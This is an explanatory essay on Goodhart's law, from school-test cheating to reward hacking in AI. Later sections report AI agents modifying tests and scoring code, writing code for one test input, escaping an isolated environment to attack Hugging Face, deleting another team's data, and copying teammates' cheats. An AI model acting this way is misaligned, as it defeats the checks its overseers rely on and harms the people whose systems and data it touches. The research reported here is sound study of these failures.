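Teachers can also raise scores by correcting their pupils' answers before submitting them. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), devised a way to detect this from the answers alone. They looked for two signs of cheating in all the answers that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000.

One sign of cheating was an odd pattern of answers, because the quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions on many pupils' sheets. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and scores in other years. They then searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. If 15 weak pupils all give the same correct answers to the last five questions, someone has probably helped them, whereas it is not suspicious for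 ten bright pupils to all get the first five right, since those are usually easy. Three further measures picked out classes whose answers were too alike overall, were much more alike on some questions than on others, or were right on hard questions and wrong on easy ones.

The other sign was a jump in scores that did not last, because pupils do not keep knowledge that they never had. Let g be the rank of a class's gain this year among all comparable classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and let h be the rank of the same pupils' gain the next year. The measure is

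g² + (1 − h)².

An ordinary class that ranks 0.5 in both years scores 0.5. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 this year and 0.5 the next, for a score of about 1.15. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.05 scores about 1.8.

Suspicious answers and unstable scores can each occur by chance, but in honest classes the two are nearly unrelated. Imagine 1,000 classes, of which 50 are in the top 5 per cent for suspicious answers. Without cheating, only two or three of those 50 should also be in the top 5 per cent for unstable scores. If 13 of them are, about ten have probably cheated. Jacob and Levitt used the classes with unremarkable answers to predict how many classes would show both signs by chance, and counted the excess as cheating. They concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year.

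The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses many cases. When the researchers tested it on real answer sheets, changing six answers for half of a class, it caught fewer than 60 per cent of the cases. When they simulated a good teacher raising scores by the same amount, it wrongly flagged only 2 per cent.

In spring 2002 the Chicago school authorities allowed a direct test of the method. A few weeks after the annual exam, more than 100 classes took another under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows average reading gains since the previous year, in points on the test's scale. The figures for randomly chosen classes combine reading and mathematics.

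| Type of class | Gain on the original exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost more than half their gains, while those with apparently excellent teachers kept all of theirs. In the second row, poor teachers seem to have cheated to make their results look normal. The city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

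Cheating also increased with the stakes. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to hold back pupils who failed. These policies raised the rate of cheating in low-scoring classes by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively. Both increases are large relative to the 1.1 per cent of classes that cheated on any one test, by the strict definition used for this comparison. High-scoring classes, which were in no danger, showed no significant change. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' exams, and so had more opportunity to cheat, were about 50 per cent more likely to do so than those who swapped classes.

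The best-known American case came later, in Atlanta. The city's superintendent, Beverly Hall, had won national praise for rising scores, but the 2009 answer sheets had an improbable number of erasures that changed wrong answers to right ones. In 2011 investigators for the state of Georgia reported that 178 teachers and principals at 44 schools had taken part in cheating. Prosecutors charged 35 people, and in 2015 a jury convicted 11 of racketeering. Hall, who denied wrongdoing, died before her trial.

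### Real gains in mathematics

Coaching pupils for a state test or cheating on it can't raise the state's NAEP scores, so a rise in those scores is good evidence that pupils learned more. Dee and Jacob used NAEP to estimate the effect of No Child Left Behind. About half of the states had similar systems before 2002, so the law should have made the most difference in the others. Dee and Jacob compared how far each group's scores departed from their earlier trend, much as Propper and colleagues had compared England with Scotland.

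By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by an estimated 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. The estimated average gain for eighth-graders was smaller and not statistically significant, although weaker students in that grade did improve. Reading scores showed no reliable change.

The gains in fourth-grade mathematics were also widely spread. They were largest at the 10th percentile and only about 4 points smaller at the 90th. If teachers everywhere had concentrated on pupils near the pass mark, the weakest pupils would probably have gained little. Chicago may therefore have been unusual, perhaps because so many of its pupils were far from passing.

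The law seems to have diverted effort from other subjects. Dee and Jacob cite a survey in which 71 per cent of school districts had cut time for at least one subject to make room for reading and mathematics. Yet NAEP science scores did not fall measurably, and the data are precise enough to rule out a drop of much more than 0.1 standard deviations. Nobody had comparable figures for art or music.

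The design is valid only if nothing else set the two groups of states apart after 2002. Dee and Jacob checked incomes, poverty and the share of pupils excluded from NAEP, and found no differences that could explain the result. They also found signs that state governments had gamed the law. States new to accountability seem to have lowered their fourth-grade mathematics standards by the equivalent of 8 to 10 NAEP points between 2003 and 2007, though the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this.

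### Exclusion and later earnings in Texas

Even an honest gain in test scores is only a means to other ends. Deming and colleagues studied whether pressure on Texas high schools affected pupils' later lives by following five cohorts who entered between 1995 and 1999.

They estimated each school's chance of getting each rating from its pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores. A school with an expected pass rate of 35 per cent had an even chance of being rated Acceptable in 1997, when the requirement was 35 per cent, but very little chance in 1998, when it was 40. They could then compare pupils at the same school in years when it was safe and years when it was at risk.

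When a school risked a Low-Performing rating, its pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade benefited. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass tenth-grade mathematics on time and 1.9 points more likely to attend a four-year college. At age 25 they earned $298 a year more, about 2 per cent of the average for such pupils. They also took more mathematics courses, including some well beyond the level of the exam, which suggests that their schools did more than coach them for it.

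In schools that had a chance of becoming Recognized, the same kind of pupil was 1.8 percentage points less likely to attend a four-year college and earned $748 a year less at 25, a loss of about 5 per cent.

The likely reason is that these schools removed weak pupils from the count. Texas ignored the scores of special education pupils when it rated a school. Normally only about 2 per cent of low-scoring pupils entered special education between eighth and tenth grade, but in schools that might become Recognized they were 2.4 percentage points more likely to do so. Low-scoring pupils at these schools also took fewer mathematics courses, and more of them left with a special education diploma, which did not require passing the exam.

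Arithmetic explains why this worked for some schools and not for others. If 78 of 100 pupils pass and a school needs 80 per cent, it can reach the threshold by excluding three who would fail, since 78 of 97 is just over 80 per cent. If only 30 of 100 pass and the school needs 40 per cent, it would have to exclude 25. Schools in danger of the lowest rating were mostly large, with many failing pupils, so they had to teach better. Schools close to a Recognized rating were about half the size, and 84 per cent of their pupils had already passed eighth-grade mathematics.

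When Deming and colleagues controlled for special education status, they no longer found harm to weak pupils. This supports their explanation without proving it, because schools may have reclassified the pupils who were already doing worst. The study also compares more pressure with less within one system, so it cannot be used to tell how Texas pupils would have done without any ratings.

Schools found other ways to improve the pool of test-takers. Deming and colleagues cite research showing that some Texas schools held weak pupils back in ninth grade, before the exam, or encouraged them to drop out. Jacob and Levitt mention studies that found schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods, and that some served lunches with more calories on test days.

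### After No Child Left Behind

No state came close to making every pupil proficient by 2014, and by then the federal government had excused most of them from the law's main requirements. In December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The new law keeps the annual tests and the separate results for poor and minority pupils, but lets each state set its own goals and decide how to deal with schools that miss them. States must also judge schools by at least one thing besides test scores and graduation rates, and many chose the share of pupils who are often absent. Each state must identify the lowest-performing 5 per cent of the schools that receive federal aid for poor pupils, and help them improve.

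These changes remove the impossible target and make a single pass rate less important, but they create new weaknesses. Schools keep their own attendance records, so they can falsify absences more easily than exam results. Because there is always a bottom 5 per cent, a school can improve and still fall into it if others improve faster. The law's overall effect is hard to estimate because it reached every state at about the same time, and because the pandemic closed schools and cancelled the tests in spring 2020, less than three years after most of the new systems began.

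The pupils from the earlier systems are now adults, and recent research has examined the long-term effects. Mansfield and Slichter (2026), in *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, estimate that a typical system with high-stakes tests in seven grades added 0.1 years to a pupil's education, equivalent to one pupil in ten staying on for an extra year. Incomes also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. They found no sign, in the skills that former pupils used at work, that teaching to the test had held them back.

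*School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, by Eren, Figlio and colleagues, links school records in one southern state to records of adult life. Among schools near the bottom of the scale, a lower rating led to fewer pupils committing crimes as adults. Accountability pressure also made pupils less likely to rely on welfare, at least until their early thirties. This fits the evidence from Texas that weak pupils gained when their school was trying to escape the lowest rating. Mansfield and Slichter's positive average effect is also compatible with the harm in schools that were trying to earn a higher rating, because those schools were a minority and reclassified only a small part of each year group.

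## Machine learning systems that maximise a score

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common in a machine learning system, so the system can learn a shortcut that raises its score without any understanding of what the score is for. Teachers who altered answer sheets in Chicago took a similar shortcut, although they knew what the tests were for.

### How training raises a reward

A modern AI system is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Suppose half of a program's answers are plain and half are flattering, and the flattering ones receive slightly higher rewards. The algorithm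 takes no account of why they scored well, so the program might flatter 51 per cent of the time after one round and almost always after enough rounds.

The reward has to be something a computer can calculate. For chess it can be a win, which is exactly what the designers want. For writing software it is often the number of automated tests the code passes, which is only an indicator of good code. No formula can calculate how helpful an answer is, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

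*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes two gaps between what developers intend and what they get. First, nobody can fully translate a goal such as satisfying human preferences into a formal objective. Second, training does not fully achieve even the formal objective, because the program has limited capacity, learns from limited data and stops training before it reaches the best possible parameters. For example, a program trained to recognise insects in outdoor photographs may instead respond to the leaves behind them, and so fail when an insect sits on an unusual background. It is therefore a simplification to say that a trained system maximises its score, since training pushes it in that direction only imperfectly.

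### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

In a 2017 experiment, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched short videos of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to be grasping the ball and earned a high reward. *Law Informs Code* (2022), which recounts the case, points out that a better reward function would easily have fixed the problem afterwards, but that experienced researchers had not foreseen it. Another program, playing a video game, killed its own character at the end of the first level because that avoided losing points in the second.

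These cases of reward hacking did no harm, and anyone who looked from another angle could see that the hand was empty. Over-optimisation is harder to notice because the system may improve for a long time before further increases in reward start to make it worse.

### An experiment with two reward models

Researchers need to know the true quality of each answer, as well as its score, to observe over-optimisation. Asking people to judge enough answers would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a program in place of human judges.

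"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" defined the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The paper used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's judgement. It then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score served as an audit measure because nothing in the optimisation responded to it.

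The researchers optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n answers to the same question, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means a wider search and so stronger optimisation.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the gold score R well:

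R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how soon it turns down. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

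The next table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from ten candidates brings most of the possible gain in quality. Choosing from 60,000 gives a worse answer than choosing from ten, although its proxy score is much higher. Quality rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, just as the value of the machinist's work does under a rising bonus.

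Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much stronger support for it than fitting a curve to those results afterwards would have been. They also found that larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger barely changed the point at which the decline began.

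Developers often try to prevent this gaming by adding a penalty to the reward for moving too far from the original model. In the experiment, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

The decline also rules out regressional failure as the only explanation. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier hospital example, the gold score could be lower than expected, but it could not fall. So either the errors were distributed differently, or the search had found kinds of answers that the proxy scored wrongly.

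The main weakness of the experiment is that it treated the gold reward model's scores as the truth, though that model could be wrong about what people like. The gold and proxy models also shared a design and may have made some of the same errors, which would make the gap between them smaller than the gap between a proxy and real people. But the pattern does not depend on a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train directly on people's comparisons.

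### What happens to features the score leaves out

Gao and colleagues observed a decline, and others have tried to prove when one must occur. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose score includes only some of them. The person wants more of every feature, but the features compete for limited resources.

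One of their examples is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the score. The starting values below are invented, and none of the four can fall below zero.

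| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system helps at first because the community started with too little revenue and engagement. Once all four features reach 5, every further gain in the score does more harm than good. The final step is the worst, since it raises the score by only 0.14 and eliminates what remained of diversity and well-being.

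The last row illustrates a general result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove. If the robot's search settles at a final state, every feature missing from the score must be at its lowest possible value there. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the score and score higher, so its search would not have settled.

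However, a feature at its minimum may not be a disaster. In the table, the total never drops below 14.14 because no feature can go below zero. The paper's second theorem says that the loss can be as large as one likes, provided that a missing feature can fall far enough and that nobody can push any feature to an extreme while keeping overall value above a fixed level. The sum-of-squares limit meets this second condition because revenue uses up attention faster and faster as it rises. The condition fails if, for example, two features can sum to at most 10 and overall value is also their sum. Raising one to 1,000 and cutting the other to −990 then leaves the value at 10, so the person need not lose anything.

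The theorems assume that the robot keeps optimising until it reaches the highest possible score. Real training stops well before that, and in the table the best place to stop was the third row. The theorems also assume that the features compete. If the recommendation system earned more revenue because of faster servers, diversity would not have to fall.

### Rare but very large errors

A score can include everything that matters and still mislead if it sometimes contains large errors, and the damage depends on how rare those errors are. Statisticians call a distribution light-tailed if extreme values become rare very quickly, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if they remain fairly common, as with people's wealth.

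Suppose a program writes many answers, and each answer's score is its true quality plus an error that is independent of quality. Each extra point of quality is ten times rarer, so for every 1,000 answers of quality 0 there are 100 of quality 1 and 10 of quality 2. In the light-tailed case, each extra point of error is 100 times rarer. In the heavy-tailed case, for every 1,000 answers with no error there are 125 with an error of one point, 37 with two, 16 with three and about three with six. The table shows the average quality of answers with a given score.

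| Score | Average quality, light-tailed error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.16 |

Choosing the answer with the highest score works very well when the errors in the scores are light-tailed, but when they are heavy-tailed it works a little up to a score of 2 and then increasingly badly. An answer with a score of 10 is then almost certainly an ordinary answer with a huge error, because errors that large are far more common than quality that high. Its expected quality is close to 0.11, the average for an answer picked at random.

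Earlier mathematical work mostly assumed that quality and error are independent, as this example does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They prove that when quality and error both follow normal distributions and quality varies more, selecting for higher scores raises quality without limit, even if the two are related. Among the very top scores, though, the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero. They call this form of Goodhart's law benign because selecting on the score still raises quality, even as the score gradually stops being informative.

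The result is much worse in the heavy-tailed example, where low-quality answers tend to have the largest errors, as might happen if a confidently wrong answer impressed the judge more than a cautious one. Selecting for ever higher scores then pushes expected quality towards zero, its minimum. Average quality is 1 before selection and, with one choice of settings, falls to about 0.01 among answers scoring above 10.

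A lighter tail can do more harm than a heavier one. In the same example, a somewhat lighter tail makes quality fall faster, to about 0.001 at the same score. How errors are related to quality can matter as much as how large the errors get.

Developers can use these results to identify a risk, but not to check whether their own system has the problem, because nobody knows how errors are distributed in a real reward. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The first half of that argument is sound for most real training. Gao and colleagues could predict their peak only because they had a gold model to measure it with. The claim that the worst case is the likely default is much weaker, because the theorems show only that it can happen.

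### Cheating by AI agents in 2026

Companies now use language models as agents that run programs, edit files and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of their training rewards passing automatic checks. The evaluation group METR tried to make its tasks robust to cheating, but in June 2025 it reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that the newest models from several developers still sometimes raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

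Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or guessing answers from file information. The models justified the shortcut in their written reasoning in 72 per cent of the cheating episodes, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

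The most serious known case happened in July 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

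In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

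| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Open-weight models (four) | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is too wide to be explained by chance. Small differences near the top mean little, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Encouragingly, Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, so training by reward does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But the figures don't show what the developers did differently, and they cover 25 scenarios rather than everyday work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself,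 though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Any estimate of how often AI systems cheat depends on catching the cheats. Researchers at Meta built a test of detection, HackBench, from 169 records of AI agents doing research. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the typical record was more than a million characters long and that records averaged 264 commands, usually with only one cheat among them. The researchers had inserted 128 of the cheats themselves, and the other 41 were real. They asked leading models to find the exact command that was a cheat. The best model scored 64.88 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this difficulty by planting loopholes whose use a computer can detect automatically, but it measures only the kinds of cheating that those loopholes allow.

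### How cheating spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study what happens when one member of a team cheats.

Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents that followed these rules had two options: they could point out the fault, or hand in working code and accept a failure on the faulty test. An agent whose code passed that test had almost certainly cheated, for instance by adding a line that returned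 the wrong answer for that one input.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' previous code. An automatic check had labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

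A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Telling agents how the system accepts code was enough to weaken an explicit rule.

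Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied cheats much more often when they carried that label. Agents can also see in the record a method that works on a problem where every honest attempt fails. Both explanations probably apply, since agents also copied rejected cheats, though less often.

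Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted", but 44 per cent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, though, none of 3,055 agents in the same networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Exposure also had some lasting effect within a single conversation. Of the agents whose first record showed an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty.

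The 94 per cent figure does not apply to AI agents in general. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for one older OpenAI model and from 17 to 58 per cent for another recent one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems that no honest agent could complete. The experiments are good evidence that a team can behave far worse than its members do alone, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

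These agents gained nothing by passing, because their parameters were fixed and Vaid gave them no reward. The tendency came from their training, and the record determined how often they acted on it.

### Benchmark scores as targets for developers

AI companies also have targets to meet. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. High scores attract customers and investors, and regulators use test results to judge whether a model is safe. A developer can therefore game a benchmark even if its model never cheats.

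Developers can game a leaderboard by entering many times and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The study found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and reveal only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

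A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score inflates its ranking, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each receive a score with a normally distributed random error, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. A company that enters only one version gets no such bonus. The ranking therefore favours companies that can test more versions, even if every voter is honest and the site counts every vote correctly.

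A benchmark score can also be too high because the model found the answers instead of solving the problems. NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term solution contamination for cases where an agent uses information that the test's designers did not mean to provide. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited the record of each attempt by 22 leading models at a set of cybersecurity tasks. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The models had real ability, but more than a third of their apparent success was false. The audit exposed the inflated scores, as NAEP did for the Texas tests.

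In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that the tests used to oversee AI come from the same industry, and respond to the same commercial pressures, as the models they are supposed to check. Developers learn what evaluators look for, and a model may do well on safety tests without becoming safer in use. Gasser and his colleagues think the problem is worse than in schools or businesses because no person has to work out how to beat the test. Training can find a way directly once benchmark results feed into the reward. People are also less single-minded than machines and often ignore an obvious way to raise their score.

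This is a reasonable warning about training, but it goes too far in suggesting that models adapt to a test while taking it, because a finished model's parameters do not change during an evaluation. A benchmark's results can shape the next model only if developers decide to train on the benchmark or similar tasks, and a regulator could ask them whether they have. A finished model can, however, respond to signs that it is being tested, if its training has taught it to.

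Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which prevents the simplest form of gaming. But it now publishes each model's cheating rate by name, and a low rate is good publicity. Developers can lower the rate by training models to cheat less everywhere or only in situations resembling Gray Swan's scenarios, and the published rate would look the same either way.

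## Do institutions and machine optimisers fail in the same way?

A published cheating rate gives an AI developer a reason to game it, just as star ratings gave English hospital managers a reason to game waiting times. Inside the developer's own training runs, another score shapes its models, and they learn to exploit it. Some writers treat the failures of institutions and of machines as a single problem. The argument for doing so has four premises:

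1. A process selects actions that raise a score.
2. The score leaves out part of the goal.
3. Some actions raise the score without serving the goal, and they are cheaper than actions that do serve it.
4. The pressure to raise the score is strong enough for the process to find those actions.

If all four premises hold, the score will rise more than the goal does, and the goal may even fall. The premises are not specific to people or machines, so the argument should apply to both wherever the premises are true.

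| Case | What the score left out | A cheap way to raise it | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet output plans | Usefulness to the buyer | Redesign a product and reprice it | Output grew, but by less than reported |
| Great Leap grain reports | The real harvest | Exaggerate | Harvests fell and famine followed |
| Chinese GDP growth | Debt and pollution | Falsify data or build on credit | Growth was mostly real |
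| Injury rates | The risk of explosions | Treat an injury with first aid only | Fewer injuries, but major accidents continued |
| Zero-Covid | Other illness and vaccination | Lock down more widely | Few Covid deaths until the policy ended |
| English waiting times | Care with no target | Alter records or delay follow-ups | Waits became much shorter |
| American test scores | Untested skills | Coach, exclude pupils or cheat | Real gains in some mathematics |
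| Reward models | Part of the "gold" model's judgement | Find answers that the proxy overrates | Quality rose, then fell |
| AI coding agents | Whether the code is correct | Write code for one test input | Wrong code passed |

### Where the premises hold

Machine training satisfies the first premise by design, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Institutions satisfy it less uniformly. Rewards and penalties changed what people did in every case, but in any given year most Chicago teachers apparently did not alter their pupils' answer sheets.

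Institutions and machine optimisers also search differently. *AGI safety from first principles* discusses a strict definition of an optimiser as a system that searches internally for plans or outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. It objects that this definition ignores the difference between planners, such as humans, and "local" optimisers, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. The director of a Soviet tank factory could think of a false report, foresee the questions it might raise and arrange to cover it next month. Gradient descent cannot look ahead in this way and only moves the parameters towards whatever has scored slightly better. A trained AI agent may still plan while it works on a task, however.

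The second premise is nearly always true, because someone has to compile the score with limited time and money. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, gives the example of scientific journals, which would ideally know whether other researchers can replicate a study before accepting it, but nobody can find out in time. People also choose measures for convenience. Manheim notes that the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index as an "easily computable" measure of a scientist's contributions, which anyone could find by sorting papers in a citation database. The premise does have exceptions, such as chess, where a win is everything the program's designer wants.

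Mihnea Moldoveanu, a management scholar, describes a commission scheme that illustrates the third premise. A salesperson earns 10 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the second million and 20 per cent on anything above that. Someone who sells $1 million each quarter earns $400,000 for the year. If the same person delays or hurries the paperwork so that all $4 million in sales closes in one quarter, the commission is $650,000. The company gets no extra sales, pays $250,000 more and has more erratic revenue.

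But gaming an indicator is not always easier than improving what it measures. Texas high schools at risk of the lowest rating had too many failing pupils to reach the target by excluding them, so they had to teach better.

The fourth premise, that the pressure is strong enough, also holds more in some cases than in others. Two Soviet regions pursued the same meat target, but there was far more fraud in one than in the other. In Vaid's experiments with teams of AI agents, one model nearly always copied an accepted cheat and another never did.

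### A general theory of proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that one mechanism, which they call proxy failure, lies behind cases like these and many others, from drug addiction to the mating displays of birds. Their first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague offered a reward for every dead rat. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay one cent for each tail instead. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon saw live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money.

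In the theory, a regulator has a goal, and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. When the proxy has consequences for the agents, and there are many ways of raising it that are partly independent of the goal, the agents come under pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. John and colleagues also explain why regulators can rarely do without proxies. A government cannot count every rat in a city or foresee everything that a reward will lead people to do, and it needs a single scale to rank its options consistently.

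An indicator can fail even when no agent intends to game it. Newborn opossums race to their mother's teats, and the losers die. One researcher watched 18 of them compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues regard speed as a proxy for an infant's health, and suggest that newborns have evolved very strong forearms, which win the race even if the rest of the body develops less well. In a commentary published with their article, the biologist Peter Nonacs disputes this example. He argues that natural selection should limit any such imbalance, because a newborn that wins a teat but dies before breeding leaves no descendants. He may be right about opossums, but best-of-n sampling supports the general point more clearly. It picks the highest-scoring answer from a list, which involves no wish to deceive, and it still produced worse answers once the list was long enough.

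The theory's main weakness is that it predicts little. According to the theory, there is a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart, but whether they diverge depends on whatever resists that pressure, so almost any outcome is consistent with it. John and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal model covering all their examples. They also say that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide in more complex systems.

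Whether a proxy has failed also depends on whose goal it is judged against. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that the same proxy may fail or succeed depending on how much of the system one considers. John and colleagues largely agree. The potato certificates of 1960 failed the Ukrainian towns that needed potatoes, but for a few months they gave district officials what they wanted.

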